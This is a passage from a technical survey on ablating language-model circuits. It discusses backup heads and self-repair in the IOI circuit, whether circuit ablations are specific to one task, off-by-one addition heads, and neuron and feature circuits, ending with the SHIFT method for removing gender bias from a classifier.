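where v(t) is the change in the logit of token t, p(t) is the probability that the intact model gave that token, and v̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. Moving every logit by the same amount counts as no change at all, which avoids the weakness of raw logits noted earlier. The method doesn't need to know the right answers.

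After the intact run, the search takes two runs per candidate and one for the second reference, for a total of 283 in GPT-2 small. With 48 prompts, the search took about 6 seconds in GPT-2 small and 6 minutes in Llama 3.1 8B. But the search can only find what compensates for a given primary set, so someone has to find the circuit first.

### How well the search finds known backups

The paper uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5.

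| How heads are ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of zeroing the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of zeroing the head after the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Growth from the first state to the second | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states matters more than how each one is measured. When Gong and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the best gradient method, its AUC rose to 0.938. The replacement value also matters little here, since growth scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with zero, mean, resampled and random replacements.

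An AUC of 0.941 is less impressive when the goal is to choose a few heads to ablate. Only four of the eight known backups are among the top eight heads by growth, and about six are in the top 20. Dividing the second effect by the first, instead of subtracting, puts all eight in the top 20, but the ratio is unstable for heads with almost no effect in the intact model.

The test is also slightly circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name-movers and seeing which heads responded. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of backups based on attention patterns, copying behaviour and small contributions in the intact model. Three of its five heads are also on the original list, and ranking heads by growth identifies the five with an AUC of 0.983.

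The researchers also tested whether any damage of similar size would expose the same heads. They scored 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in harm to the task, change in output and depth in the model. When these sets replaced the name-movers as the primary set, the AUC on new prompts was only about 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name-movers in particular. Leaving name-movers out of the primary set also harms the search less than adding unrelated heads. One name-mover alone gives an AUC of 0.94, while adding four unrelated heads to all three name-movers lowers it to 0.74.

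To check that the response of these heads repairs the behaviour, the researchers removed the name-movers and held chosen heads at their normal output so that they could not react. Holding the eight known backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and holding the eight heads with the most growth lowered it by 0.90. Holding random sets of eight lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

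### Finding the backups is not the same as removing the task

Gong and colleagues also removed the name-movers together with different sets of eight heads. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ablated and intact models' predictions on unrelated text.

| Removed along with the name-movers | IOI accuracy | Change on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| 8 known backups | 71.4% | 0.09 |
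| Top 8 by growth | 77.9% | 0.14 |
| Next 8 by growth | 55.2% | 0.86 |
| Top 8 by the best intact gradient method | 18.0% | 0.47 |

Removing the top eight heads by growth does little harm to other text, but it leaves more of the task intact than removing the known backups. The two removals produce fairly similar predictions, with a divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random heads. But their margins differ by 0.99 on average, not much less than the 1.24 for random heads, so the match is not as close as the paper presents it.

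Ablating the heads chosen by the gradient method damages IOI the most, although none of them is a known backup head. But an accuracy of 18% may not mean that the model has lost the capability. If accuracy measures how often the model ranks the right name above the wrong one, guessing would give 50%. A model that ranks the wrong name higher 82% of the time still distinguishes the two names.

### Results on other models

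No other model has a labelled set of backups, so Gong and colleagues tested eight larger or differently trained models another way, using induction on random tokens. They took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set, removed ten more heads chosen by each method, and measured the total drop in the correct token's log-probability. The table divides that drop by the drop for ten random heads, so a score of 1 means the method did no better than random. The last column gives the result for the model's next ten strongest induction heads.

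| Model | Growth | Single ablation | Best gradient method on IOI | Next induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia 410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
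| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

Growth beats random choice in every model, but it has no clear lead over the other methods. Averaged over model families, it scores 6.70 and the gradient method 6.86, even though the gradient method uses only the intact model. Both averages depend heavily on Qwen. The test also gives higher scores for more damage, and the IOI results show that damage is a poor guide to whether a method has found the backups.

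In a more direct test, the researchers compared each head's growth with how much it contributed to the repair on new prompts, using 12 combinations of circuit part and prompt format in GPT-2 small. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12. Growth identifies the name-movers' backups well, but it is a poor guide to which heads compensate for the loss of other parts.

### Interactions with the negative heads

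Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, treats a series of interventions as equations to solve. Write a(i) for the strength of the intervention on part i. The simplest prediction gives each part a fixed effect x(i), and a richer one adds a term for every pair:

response = sum of x(i) a(i) + sum of x(i, j) a(i) a(j) + error

The procedure first fits the simple version, tests it on interventions not used in the fit, and adds pair interactions only if the errors show they are needed. For one behaviour of Qwen2.5 7B, the simple version explained 98.3% of the variation in new responses, and adding pair interactions did not measurably improve it. Pair interactions were needed for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Erramilli tested three pairs of head groups there, and the interaction between name-movers and negative name-movers improved the predictions most.

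That result fits the direct contributions above. If the negative heads suppress what the name-movers write, they have less to suppress once the name-movers are gone. For example, if ablating the negative heads raises the margin by 1.0 in the intact model but by only 0.2 after the name-movers have been removed, the interaction is +0.8, the same sign that a backup would produce. A positive interaction can therefore mean either that other components have begun to compensate for the removal or that components which opposed the removed ones now suppress less.

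### An opposition that was already there

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is the release of a response already built into the model. They tested four instruction-tuned models (7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) on judging whether statements are true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the answer.

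Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength. Let a be a core neuron's normal activity on a statement, and m the midpoint between a and its activity on the partner statement. They set the activity to

m + λ × (a − m)

The number λ controls the neuron's value. At λ = 1 the neuron behaves normally, at 0 it has the same value for both statements, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite answer.

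They then measured the contribution E of a later unit, such as a neuron or part of a head's output, at each dose. E is the amount by which the right answer's margin falls when the unit's activity is replaced with its activity on the partner statement. A positive E means that the unit supports the right answer, and a negative E means that it opposes it. The proposed law is a straight line:

E = own + γ × λ

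The slope γ is fixed for each unit, and "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that comes from sources other than the core. One neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3 8B has an own value of −0.015 and a slope of −0.032. According to the line, its contribution is −0.047 in the intact model, −0.015 at a dose of 0 and +0.017 at a dose of −1. On this account, the neuron responds to the core in the same way throughout, although comparing only the first and last values would suggest that it had switched from opposing to helping.

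Of 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The paper calls the 52 units with negative slopes counterweights, since their support rises as the core's signal falls. It calls the 16 with positive slopes relays, since their support falls along with the signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65–91% of the variation at doses of 0.5 and −0.5. Slopes tend to be stronger when the core's output direction more closely matches what the unit reads, which researchers can calculate from the weights without running the model.

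The figure of 68 counts slopes, though, and does not mean that the responses were straight lines. On the two held-out doses, a curve through the same three points had less than a sixth of the line's squared error, relative to measurement noise. The researchers acknowledge that their tests establish a smooth response that a line describes fairly well, but not an exactly linear one. The response levels off past a dose of −1. The researchers also chose units whose outputs favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not apply elsewhere.

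Zero ablation also needs care because it can reverse or strengthen a neuron's signal instead of removing it. Suppose a core neuron has an activity of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. On the dose scale, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the neuron past its value for "false". On the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which doubles the normal signal. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the sample is balanced, but for some pairs its dose was as large as 5.1 in either direction.

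### Where the two accounts conflict

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on IOI, varying the signal in two of the three name-movers. Seven of the ten later heads they examined responded reliably and roughly linearly, all with negative slopes. A negative name-mover, the head that McDougall and colleagues had studied, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. A backup head had the next steepest, at −0.13.

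The "seven of ten" figure overstates the evidence about backups. The paper lists head 6 in layer 11 as a backup, but Gong and colleagues say it is not one of Wang's eight. Of those eight, four follow the law, two show no reliable response, and two are in the same layer as the altered name-movers, so the change can't affect them.

The papers seem to disagree about head 6 in layer 10, but the disagreement may come from how they measure it. Gong and colleagues use the head as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21 when they delete three name-movers. Ahmad and colleagues alter two name-movers and measure total effects. They find a slope of −0.012 with a standard error of 0.007, too small to distinguish from zero. With different reference values, all ten heads have reliable slopes.

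The more basic conflict is over how the response develops as the circuit loses signal. A backup that switches on should do little until the loss is large enough and then respond sharply, whereas a fixed response should grow in proportion to the loss from the start. Gong and colleagues also weakened the name-movers in steps, so their data are relevant here.

| Share of name-movers' output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
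|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.583 | 2.502 | 2.441 | 2.398 | 2.357 |
| Size of backups' output, relative to intact | 1.000 | 1.038 | 1.077 | 1.114 | 1.150 |
| Further drop from ablating one backup (average) | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

Each step adds almost the same amount to the backups' importance, 0.014 or 0.015, with no sign of a threshold. The backups also matter somewhat before anything is removed. Both facts suggest that the backups are already active and respond in proportion to the removal, rather than lying dormant until they are needed. However, these figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts. Sharp switches at different levels could also average out to a straight line.

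The paper on doses calls any unit with a negative slope a counterweight, whether it opposes the behaviour less as the core weakens or supports it more. Taken together, the known backups support the right name in the intact model and do so more strongly after the removal, so "backup" still describes them well even if their response is proportional.

Conditional co-ablation mostly misses heads that compensate by opposing less. It ranks heads by how much their effect grows in size, so a head whose opposition shrinks towards zero gets a negative score, even though this restores part of the margin. Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out components that respond only under ablation.

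An experiment could distinguish between these accounts by weakening all three name-movers in small steps and measuring each backup separately, on individual prompts, with normalisation held fixed. If a backup works as a switch, its output would stay flat at first and then change, whereas a standing response would change from the first step. Repeating the removal with the negative heads held at their normal output would show how much of the repair comes from those heads suppressing the answer less.

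### A concept with no obvious backup

For some behaviours, the rest of the model shows little sign of compensating. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, removing just 20 edges disrupted the preference for living or lifeless nouns in all four models, while removing random edges did no comparable harm. If a compact backup circuit could have replaced those edges, much of the preference should have survived.

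This is only indirect evidence that no such backup exists. The first MLP block is the most important component, or close to it, in every model. It comes so early that cutting its connections could deprive both the main route and any backup of input. The IOI name-movers are near the end of the model, so removing them leaves the earlier signals available to other heads. A stronger test for animacy would remove late edges, then repeat the search on the damaged model.

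Three repeated searches in each model found largely the same edges, with an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0, so the ranking is stable. But all the searches used the study's single sentence pattern, and other sentences about living things may depend on different routes.

### Removing, searching again and retesting

Since an intact model doesn't reveal everything that can support a behaviour, one search and one ablation are not enough. The experiments above suggest a loop:

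1. Ablate the circuit and measure the target behaviour on new prompts, using a margin as well as accuracy.
2. Keep the circuit ablated and measure each remaining component again. Include MLP blocks, since McGrath and colleagues found compensation there and a search limited to heads would miss it.
3. Select components whose effect has grown, and check its sign. Add a component only if ablating it lowers the margin in the damaged model.
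4. Ablate the enlarged set as a whole, and compare it with random sets of the same size and mix.
5. Retest the target and the abilities that the model should keep, then search again from the new state.

The sign check in step 3 helps researchers avoid ablating a component that responded to the removal but still opposes the right answer. The Llama neuron described above, for example, still has a contribution of −0.015 at a dose of 0, when the core's signal is gone. Ablating it would probably make the behaviour slightly stronger.

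Later rounds take about half as much computation as the first because they reuse the measurements on the intact model. After three name-movers and eight further heads are removed from GPT-2 small, the next search needs 133 runs for the remaining heads and one for the new reference. But the harm to other abilities can rise quickly. When heads were ranked by growth, removing the second group of eight changed predictions on unrelated text about six times as much as removing the first. The loop should stop when removing another group harms the target capability no more than removing a matched random set, or when the harm to other abilities outweighs the value of the removal.

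## Damage to other tasks

Ablating a circuit is a good way to remove a capability only if it harms that capability much more than the model's other abilities. Li and Subramani tested this by finding circuits for six tasks, ablating each circuit and measuring accuracy on all six. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP blocks, accuracy on a task fell about as much after ablating another task's circuit as after ablating its own. Circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied a lot from one example to the next.

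### How the experiment worked

In the Addition task, the model adds two-digit numbers. In Boolean Logic, it evaluates expressions such as "true and (false or true)". The third task is indirect object identification (IOI). In CopyColors, the model reads about coloured objects, then picks the colour of one from lettered options. The last two tasks, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, consist of science exam questions, also with lettered options. The five models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

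For each task and model, the procedure was:

1. Pair 1,000 prompts with corrupted versions.
2. Score every component on each prompt, and keep the top 10%. This gives one small circuit per prompt.
3. Define the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of these small circuits.
4. Zero the task's circuit, and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts from each task.

Li and Subramani did this for components and again for MLP neurons. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG (described earlier) and relevance patching (RelP), which is similar but calculates its gradients as if attention patterns and normalisation were fixed.

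They measured how much a task depends on its circuit by comparing the circuit with a matched random control:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

To measure specificity, write drop(A, B) for the fall in accuracy on task A when task B's circuit is ablated:

specificity gap of A = drop(A, A) − average of drop(A, B) over the other five tasks B

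Suppose a model gets 90% of additions right. Ablating the Addition circuit lowers its accuracy to 30%, and ablating the control set instead lowers it to 75%, so the necessity is (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5. If ablating the other five circuits leaves Addition at 70% on average, the drop is 20 points instead of 60, and the specificity gap is 60 − 20 = 40 points. If those ablations also leave Addition at 30%, the gap is zero but the necessity is still 0.5, so a circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it.

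The table gives averages over tasks and models, except in the last column, which gives medians. That column shows how much of each prompt's small circuit belongs to the task's circuit, so a high figure means the same parts recur across prompts.

| Circuit | Necessity | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points | 88.6% |
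| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points | 78.4% |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points | 3.9% |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points | 4.5% |

Zero and mean ablation give similar overall results, and the contrast between components and neurons appears with both.

### Circuits that contain most of the MLP blocks

The EAP-IG component circuits contain a small share of all components but most of each model's MLP blocks. The sizes and compositions that Li and Subramani report imply that each of the six circuits in Gemma 2 2B contains about 19 to 24 of the 26 MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits contain about 16 to 28 of the 28 blocks, and the Addition circuit contains all of them. Zeroing that many MLP blocks would probably ruin a model's performance on almost any task. If every removal ruins every task, the specificity gap will be close to zero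 regardless of what each task depends on.

These numbers also reveal a problem with the control. Li and Subramani say they drew it from outside the circuit and matched both the circuit's size and its mix of heads and MLP blocks. But the Addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B leaves no MLP blocks to draw from, and the one in Gemma 2 2B leaves about two, so the control sets for these circuits can't have matched both. The necessity of 0.56 may therefore partly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing heads. The neuron circuits don't have this problem, because they contain only a small fraction of the available neurons.

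The RelP results fit this explanation. In the two Gemma models, where RelP's circuits contain at most half of the MLP blocks, the average gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, where most of the circuits contain more than half, the average gaps are between −1.0 and 1.1 points. The overall average of 5.4 comes almost entirely from the Gemma models.

The gap of 0.7 points is good evidence that these particular circuits are useless for targeted removal. It is weaker evidence about circuits of a few attention heads, like those in the retrieval and induction experiments described earlier. Li and Subramani also tried smaller circuits, but those built from the top 5% of components were mostly no more specific. These smaller circuits also contain many MLP blocks, and the 5% Addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B includes nearly all of the model's 28.

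### Neurons and features are more specific but less consistent

Ablating a small number of neurons can do a lot of damage. In Gemma 2 2B, the ARC Challenge circuit has only about 170 of the model's 239,616 neurons. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit removes all accuracy on Addition and 55–72% of it on CopyColors and the two ARC tasks. Ablating another task's circuit still removes 26–31% of the accuracy on these four tasks, so even the neuron circuits have substantial side effects. Larger neuron circuits are also less specific. Using the top 30% of neurons per prompt instead of the top 10% reduces the average gap to 18.1 points for EAP-IG and 14.8 for RelP.

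The low recurrence of neurons is a serious problem for removal because a permanent ablation needs a fixed set of neurons, and a model may use different ones on different prompts. The clearest example is IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit didn't lower accuracy at all.

Li and Subramani found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. These separate networks rewrite the residual stream as a sum of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. The table shows the results with EAP-IG, with gaps given as percentages of each task's intact accuracy, not percentage points.

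| Circuit in Gemma 2 2B | Specificity gap | Average share that recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Components | −0.2% | at least 91% on every task |
| Neurons | 29.7% | 9.4% |
| Features | 28.3% | 17.3% |

The feature circuits average 226 features, about a tenth of the neuron circuits' average of 2,242 neurons, but they are almost exactly as specific. Most of their advantage in recurrence comes from Addition, where recurrence is 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Using autoencoders with four times as many features didn't increase recurrence on the three tasks the researchers checked.

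Removing the 256 features that recur across IOI prompts again did not damage IOI accuracy, which stayed at 100%. But removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between prompts. This seems likely, since the names change from prompt to prompt.

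### Two scoring methods find different circuits

EAP-IG and RelP often rank the importance of components differently, with an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between their scores. The two methods' circuits for the same task have a Jaccard index of 0.23 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either), while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks have an index of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affects which components are in the circuit more than the choice of task does.

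One likely reason is that RelP treats attention patterns as fixed, so its scores leave out a component's effect on where later heads attend. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work through this effect. EAP-IG scores include it. EAP-IG also selects more early components than RelP and, in the Gemma models, almost only MLP blocks.

Despite this disagreement, the specificity gap is much larger for neurons than for components under both methods. That makes the contrast more convincing than either method's list of components. It also means a failed removal may be due to the search method rather than to how the model organises the task.

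### Why circuits for different tasks overlap

In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components. Fourteen are MLP blocks, half of the model's total. The other three are attention heads, whose attention patterns Li and Subramani recorded on 16 prompts from each task. One mostly attends to the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that contribute little on a given prompt. Another attends to the words that matter for the current task, such as digits in Addition and names in IOI. The third divides its attention between the start of the text and the prompt, including the answer labels in the multiple-choice tasks. These look like general-purpose heads, although attention patterns alone can't show what the model would lose without them.

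The same MLP blocks may appear in the circuits of different tasks for a similar reason. Li and Subramani suggest that every task needs these blocks for functions such as retrieving stored knowledge and converting tokens into a more useful form. If so, a good circuit search will keep finding them, and removing them will damage other tasks.

A second possible cause is that one component can serve several unrelated tasks. Models represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, so two tasks may share an MLP block while using different features within it. This would explain why neurons are more specific, since dividing a block into thousands of neurons can separate some of the tasks.

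The search methods may also favour shared components because they score components on only one task at a time. Suppose that losing a certain MLP block costs 10 points on every task, while losing a certain head costs 2 points on one task and nothing elsewhere. EAP-IG will rank the block first for all the tasks. Subtracting each component's average effect on the other tasks would give the block a score of 0 and the head a score of 2, so the head, which is the better target for removal, would rank first.

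Two methods compare tasks. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1. They report that a version that contrasts tasks can suppress one of two abilities, following instructions or learning from examples in the prompt, without disrupting the other. *Beyond Patching* compares the gradient directions that tasks produce in each head or MLP weight matrix. It counts a unit as shared only if both tasks rely on it and the directions agree, which could help distinguish units that do the same thing for both tasks from units that do something different for each. The classification is based on gradients, so ablation would still have to confirm it.

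A head's role isn't fixed, however. Nam and colleagues fitted their numbers ten times from different random starting points. Across tasks, 84% of heads clearly helped or hindered in at least one run. But in most of the models, fewer than 5% of heads helped in every run on tests of syntax and common sense. A label such as "specific to syntax" may therefore hold only while certain other heads are active.

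The design of the tasks probably adds to the overlap too. Three of the six are multiple-choice, and their corrupted prompts change only the order of the options. The search therefore targets components that pick the right letter rather than those that store scientific knowledge. Ablating an ARC circuit could stop a model from choosing the right option while leaving that knowledge intact.

### What overlap can and can't show

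Some overlap is unavoidable when circuits are large relative to the pool they come from. Two sets of 22 MLP blocks chosen from Gemma 2 2B's 26 must share at least 18, for a Jaccard index of at least 0.69. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) accounts for circuit size in a study of models that use separate groups of components for two rules. It reports an index of 0.211 between the two circuits, compared with 0.141 expected from their size alone. The components specific to one rule did not help with the other. But within a single task, circuits found from different sets of inputs could differ in structure and still substitute for each other.

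Overlap also varies between models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared IOI with a task about coloured objects. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL.

Hanna and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Li and Subramani's. They kept one task's circuit, corrupted the rest of the model and tested the model on a different task. Circuits for closely related tasks, such as naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, worked on each other's tasks. Most other pairs scored near zero, which suggests that the circuits are specific to their tasks.

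A circuit can look specific to one task when only that circuit is kept, even though removing it damages other tasks. Suppose task A needs a shared part s and its own part a, while task B needs s and its own part b. Keeping only B's circuit, s and b, breaks task A because a is missing, so the circuit looks specific to B. Removing B's circuit also breaks task A, because s is missing, and only this second test shows what a removal would damage.

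Tests that keep a circuit have other limits. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures overlap and performance separately because a circuit can support another task even when the two tasks' circuits share few edges. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that a circuit may do well on another task partly because it leaves out components that hurt performance on that task.

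### Ablating only what is exclusive to a task

One remedy is to spare the components that circuits share and ablate only the rest. Li and Subramani tried this on pairs of circuits, separately ablating the components found in both circuits, only in the first, and only in the second. For this experiment they used a stricter definition of a circuit, counting only components that appeared in the small circuit for every prompt.

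Ablating only the components exclusive to one task mostly failed to protect other tasks, harming them about as much as the target task, or more. For Boolean Logic, IOI and CopyColors, it also did little more harm to the target than ablating a random set of components. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except Addition. Li and Subramani suggest that some exclusive components are errors of the search method, and that others help with the task but can't support it by themselves. Shared components can also have backup paths, so removing a few exclusive ones may not be enough to disable a task.

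Addition was the exception. Ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the model's accuracy on Addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks. This was the most selective removal in the study, but a 25% loss on unrelated tasks is still large. The exclusive set probably includes several MLP blocks, at least in Llama 3.2 3B, where the Addition circuit contains all 28 blocks and no other task's circuit contains more than about 21. Addition may also be easier to break than the other tasks, because a small error in the number makes the answer wrong.

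### Off-by-one addition

Removing a group of heads can be much more selective than this. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied arithmetic in which every answer is one too high. After examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", the model should complete "3+3=" with 7. With 16 examples in the prompt, Gemma 2 9B got this right 86% of the time.

Ye and colleagues used path patching to find 18 heads involved in adding the extra one. In their account, the model computes the ordinary sum in its earlier layers. Eight previous-token heads detect that each example's answer differs from the model's prediction. Six function-induction heads then carry the "+1" to the final equals sign, where four more heads in the last layers help produce the answer.

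Ablating the six function-induction heads reduced accuracy on off-by-one addition from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. The ablation replaced each head's output with its output on the same prompt with ordinary sums. Ablating six random heads had little effect. Zero and mean ablation of the function-induction heads gave the same result, so the effect didn't depend on copying in activity from ordinary addition. Ablating the corresponding heads in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B also returned those models to ordinary addition.

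The structure of the task helps explain why this worked so well. The model seems to compute the ordinary answer first and change it afterwards, so removing the late change leaves the ordinary answer. In most pairs of capabilities, the one being removed doesn't build on the one being kept, and there may be no late step to remove.

The removal is also less specific than it appears from the two percentages. Ye and colleagues found that the same six heads help with several other tasks that involve shifting an answer, such as adding two to every sum, answering a multiple-choice question with the letter after the correct one, and the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places further along. Ablating the heads lowered accuracy on all of these tasks, to 12% on the shifted multiple-choice questions and 36% on a two-place cipher. Ablating three more heads brought both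 to about zero.

The heads matter for a more useful skill as well, adding in base 8. Some sums look the same in base 8 as in ordinary arithmetic, and others require the model to adjust one or both digits. Ye and colleagues tested 100 prompts of each kind:

| Digits to adjust | Right with the heads | Right without them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93% | 100% |
| The last digit | 14% | 0% |
| Both | 16% | 0% |

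Without the heads, the model never adjusts a digit, which prevents unnecessary changes but also removes what little ability it had to add in base 8. Ye and colleagues warn that zeroing such heads to make a model more truthful could harm useful abilities for the same reason.

The check on ordinary addition was narrow too. The 100% figure is how often the model went back to its usual answer on the off-by-one prompts. The main experiment didn't ablate the heads on ordinary addition prompts, where they also seem to have a role. In a separate test, adding the heads' output from ordinary addition prompts to a simple copying prompt raised the score of the right number and lowered the score of the number below it.

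### What the results imply for single components

Some of Li and Subramani's smallest circuits contain only one component, although their study wasn't designed to compare circuits with single components. When they kept the top 1% of components per prompt in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's circuits for IOI, Boolean Logic and both ARC tasks each consisted of one MLP block. The overlaps they report imply that all four were the same block, so ablating it to remove one of these tasks affects the other three just as directly. The Addition circuit at this size had two other blocks, and Addition circuits this small were specific in most models.

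Single attention heads are probably safer to ablate than MLP blocks. Only three of Llama 3.2 3B's 672 heads belong to all six circuits, compared with half of its MLP blocks. But a single head often contributes too little to a task for its ablation to remove the capability. In off-by-one addition, patching the strongest head's direct effect on the output moved the model only 27% of the way back to the ordinary answer, measured by the logit margin. Ablating more heads can remove the rest of the capability, but each additional head may also serve other tasks.

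The study provides incomplete evidence for choosing between the two approaches. It measured accuracy on six short tasks, but not logit margins, loss on general text or performance on multi-step problems. Its largest model has 4 billion parameters. It also didn't match the ablations by how much of the target capability they removed.

It also removed whole components, not individual edges, which might be easier to separate by task. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined circuits for tasks in which models rate text. In Gemma 3 12B, the circuits for any two tasks shared about half or more of their components. In Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 3 27B, the circuits used largely the same components but overlapped less in the edges between them. If two tasks use the same MLP block through different edges, cutting only one task's edges could spare the other task.

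## Removing neurons or learned features instead of whole heads

Ablating a whole head or MLP block often harms other tasks because one component can contribute to several. Ablating smaller units may remove one capability and keep the rest. The main candidates are neurons, which are already part of the model, and features, which researchers learn from the model's activity. Li and Subramani's neuron and feature circuits were much more specific than their component circuits, but even a small unit can contribute to several tasks.

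### Why the choice of unit matters

Suppose a head outputs two numbers that together carry two signals, A in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and B in the direction (0.8, −0.6). Later components measure each signal by taking the dot product of the output and the signal's direction. When both signals have a strength of 5, the output is (3, 4) + (4, −3) = (7, 1).

| Removed | Output | Strength of A | Strength of B |
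|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (7, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Whole head | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| First number | (0, 1) | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Second number | (7, 0) | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Signal A | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 |

Zeroing the first number nearly destroys both signals, and zeroing the second removes neither. Removing signal A while leaving B intact requires subtracting A along its own direction. Real models have more signals than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and subtracting one signal also changes others slightly.

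Sparse autoencoders, described earlier, try to find these directions. They rewrite a vector x from inside the model as

x = f(1) × v(1) + f(2) × v(2) + … + b + error

Here v(i) is the direction of feature i, f(i) is its activity on the current input, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of x and penalises the features' total activity. To ablate a feature, researchers usually set f(i) to zero and leave every other term unchanged, including the error.

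### Circuits made of features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) worked with Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. They trained autoencoders on its embeddings and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each autoencoder has 64 times as many features as its input has dimensions.

The search for a circuit treats every feature as a node, estimates each one's effect with integrated gradients, and keeps those whose effect exceeds a threshold. Without a corrupted prompt to compare with, it estimates the effect of setting the feature to zero. The errors are nodes too, because they account for 1–15% of the variation in the model's activity, and any task information in them would survive the removal of every feature.

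The first test was subject–verb agreement. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. Ablating a few nodes eliminated the ability, even with all the error terms left in place, while eliminating it by ablating neurons required removing hundreds of them.

Even features can serve more than one task. The model must find the right verb across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like…") and across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars…"). The circuits for these two tasks share over 85% of their features, so ablating either circuit would probably disable both abilities.

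### Removing a classifier's reliance on gender

Marks and colleagues used feature circuits to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading signal. Their procedure, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the feature circuit that explains the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The evidence is the text on which the feature is most active and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is ablated.
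3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still ablated.

They tested it on Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using Pythia-70M's average activity in the second-to-last layer, without changing the language model. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly.

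The circuit contained 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many of the 67 detected gendered pronouns or names. One ablated feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" more likely. The researchers kept a feature that responded to nursing terms such as "RN".

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column below shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50% in that column.

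| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

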